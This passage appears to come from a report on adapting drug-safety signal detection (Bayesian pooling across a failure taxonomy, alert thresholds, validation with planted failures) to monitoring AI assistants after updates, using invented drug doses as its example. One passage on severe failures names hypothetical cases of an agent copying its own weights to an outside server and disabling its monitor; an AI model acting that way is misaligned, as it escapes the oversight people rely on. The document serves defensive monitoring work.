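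*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether pooling helped by comparing how well models with and without partial pooling across five tasks predicted held-out results. The pooled model for individual participants predicted best. A monitoring team could run a similar test on past updates by hiding one leaf's count and predicting it from its siblings, then from the whole tree. If the siblings predict the count no better than the whole tree does, grouping them under that branch doesn't improve the prediction.

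### Invented drug doses after an update

Suppose a developer replaces version A of an assistant with version B, and one branch of the developer's failure taxonomy covers invented facts in professional advice. The monitoring team has searched five times as many relevant conversations from version A as from version B, so it expects a fifth as many cases from version B if both versions fail at the same rate.

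| Leaf | Cases under A | Expected under B | Observed under B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case law | 30 | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Medical references | 25 | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Tax rules | 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Drug doses | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Whole branch | 60 | 12 | 26 | 2.2 |

Without pooling, only case law raises an alert under the usual IC rule. The single invented dose is weak evidence, because at least one would occur by chance about a third of the time.

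The three siblings of the drug doses leaf have 25 cases against an expected 11.6, a ratio of about 2.16. A gamma prior with shape 4 and this mean is Gamma(4, 1.86). Adding the leaf's one case and its expected 0.4 gives Gamma(5, 2.26). The share of this distribution above 1 is the model's probability that the rate of invented doses has risen, which is 92%.

However, the probability was already 88% before the model counted the invented dose. If version B had invented no doses at all, it would still be 81%. The result also depends on the prior:

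| Prior for drug doses | Probability of a rise before the leaf's own data | After one case against 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on no effect, shape 4 | 43% | 55% |
| Centred on siblings, shape 1 | 63% | 79% |
| Centred on siblings, shape 4 | 88% | 92% |
| Centred on siblings, shape 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

With shape 4, the leaf's own data multiply the odds of a rise by only about 1.6, whether the prior is centred on the siblings or on no effect. An alert that gave only the 92% would mislead clinicians into assuming that most of the evidence concerned drug doses. The alert should show the leaf's observed and expected counts, the probability of a rise from the siblings alone, and the probability after adding the leaf's own data.

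A shape of 4 assumes that the true ratios have a standard deviation of half their mean. Data from three siblings can't establish this. Their ratios differ by less than chance alone would usually produce, so a model that estimated the spread from them would switch to complete pooling and give a probability above 99.9%. The team should estimate the spread from many branches and past updates. It could also report results for a range of plausible priors, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do, instead of choosing one. The three priors centred on the siblings give probabilities from 79% to 99.7%.

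The team would do better to raise this alert for the whole branch. Cases of invented facts in professional advice have roughly doubled, with 26 against 12 expected. If the expected count were exact, chance would produce 26 or more cases about 0.03% of the time. That count is an estimate from 60 old cases, and allowing for its uncertainty raises the probability to about 0.13%, which is still strong evidence of an increase. Case law does not explain the whole increase, because the other three leaves together have 12 cases against 6 expected.

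The team can then look for more invented doses, whereas drug safety analysts usually have to wait for reports. If it searched 25 times as many dosing conversations, it would expect ten cases at the old rate. An alert set at 18 or more cases would have a 1.4% chance of going off if the rate hadn't changed, and about an 80% chance if the rate had risen as much as the siblings' did. The team can use the pooled result to decide what to review, even though that result can't establish that this particular failure has increased.

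### Setting a threshold that reviewers can live with

To set the threshold, the team can take two periods from the old version's logs and treat the later one as if it came from a new model. Every alert is then false, as far as anyone knows. The team repeats this with many pairs of periods and adjusts the threshold until the number of alerts suits its reviewers. If the reviewers can investigate ten alerts a week, a threshold that produces four in quiet weeks leaves time for six more when something changes.

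The European Medicines Agency advises organisations to test a detection system on the database where they will use it, and to retest it as the data change. It also says that raising the minimum number of reports limits false alerts better than raising the minimum ratio. Requiring three cases in each leaf would defeat much of the purpose of a pooled system, but requiring one would prevent alerts for leaves with no cases.

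The agency also notes that precision seems to fall the longer a medicine has been on the market, so it may make sense to change the threshold or effort over time. An AI model can change substantially with each release, which suggests concentrating reviewers' hours in the weeks after each release.

The main error that pooling introduces is that a real problem in one part of a branch can trigger false alerts for harmless leaves elsewhere in it, and tests on quiet periods can't detect this. Suppose the team raises an alert for a leaf whenever the probability of a rise exceeds 90%, using the shape 4 prior. If the siblings' counts match expectations, the drug-dose leaf needs four cases for an alert, and a harmless leaf would reach that number about 0.08% of the time. If the siblings' ratio is 2.16, one case is enough, and a harmless leaf would reach it 33% of the time.

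With one alert for the branch, the team would avoid sending reviewers four separate alerts about what may be a single problem. Sidhu and colleagues recommend merging duplicates and recording both false and missed alerts. To estimate how many problems the system misses, the team also has to investigate some randomly chosen leaves below the threshold, because otherwise its records will contain only the failures the system found.

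### Severe failures bypass the statistics

Some failures are serious enough to review before a pattern appears. The European Medicines Agency recommends keeping a list of designated medical events, and assessors review reports of these events regardless of the statistical results. Many of the events, such as the severe skin reaction Stevens-Johnson syndrome, usually result from medicines, so even a single report is worrying. The list also includes other serious events that assessors should not miss. It is relatively short, and the agency advises reviewing it periodically in light of experience.

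The team should investigate even a single report of a catastrophic failure, whether or not the rate has risen, so these reports don't need pooling. An AI developer's list of such failures might include an agent copying its own model weights to an outside server, an agent disabling the system that monitors it, and a chatbot giving usable instructions for a biological weapon. The team may also be able to see directly in the log what the model did, while a drug report usually leaves doubt about whether the medicine caused the reaction.

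Severe reports should reach a person before the pooled model runs. Otherwise, sibling categories with few reports could lower a severe report's score and move it down the queue. Sidhu and colleagues similarly propose that rules for reducing the number of alerts must not hide high-severity categories or new kinds of anomaly.

The list needs narrow definitions. The European Medicines Agency suggests highlighting reports that mention a death but warns that prioritizing all of them may produce many false signals, because the seriousness of an event doesn't show that the medicine caused it. A developer that escalated every conversation mentioning death would have the same problem.

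The invented drug dose may also belong on this route. If the dose could kill someone, a clinician should read that conversation immediately, whether the pooled model's probability is 92% or 55%. The team would then use the probability only to decide how hard to look for other cases.

### Testing on past and planted failures

A validation plan should begin with a list of real failures from earlier versions and the date the team recognised each one. The team replays its logs in order, giving the pooled and unpooled systems only the data available at the time, and records when each would have raised an alert. The list should include failures discovered through user complaints or by outside researchers, because a list of only those found by existing alerts would make the existing system look better than it is.

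The team should use older incidents to choose the taxonomy level, prior and threshold, and reserve later ones for testing. The GSK study of drug reports did not split its data this way.

Real incidents may be too few to measure the difference, so the team can also plant failures in quiet periods. It can copy confirmed failures into the logs before the classifier runs, so that the test includes mistakes by the classifier and the reviewers. Some trials should add failures to a single leaf and others to a whole branch, in varying amounts. The team should score the two kinds of trial separately, because a combined score would mostly reflect how many of each it ran. It should also count false alerts for the unchanged siblings of a leaf that received planted failures, since quiet periods without planted failures do not test for these.

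As a control, the team can shuffle the leaves among branches, as in the test for correlated failures, and run the pooled system on perhaps 200 shuffled taxonomies. If the system finds past incidents no better with the real taxonomy than with a typical shuffled one, the real branches add nothing, and any advantage must come from pooling in general.

Comparing the real taxonomy with shuffled ones is a fair test only with real incidents, because if the team plants a rise across one of the real taxonomy's branches, that taxonomy will almost certainly outperform the shuffled ones.

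A fair comparison of pooled and unpooled alerts keeps the reviewers' workload equal, since a looser threshold could have produced most of the apparent gain in the GSK study. Reviewers may need longer to investigate a branch than a leaf, so hours are a better measure of workload than the number of alerts.

Even then, a small test could easily mislead. Suppose that in a set of 40 past incidents, the pooled system finds six that the unpooled system misses, and misses two that the unpooled system finds. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 29% of the time. A split of twelve to two would be much more convincing, because chance would produce one at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

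If the pooled system does well, the team can write down its rules and then run it silently alongside the existing one for several releases. Reviewers should investigate alerts from both systems without knowing which one raised them, because a reviewer who knows that an alert rests mostly on sibling data may search the leaf less thoroughly.
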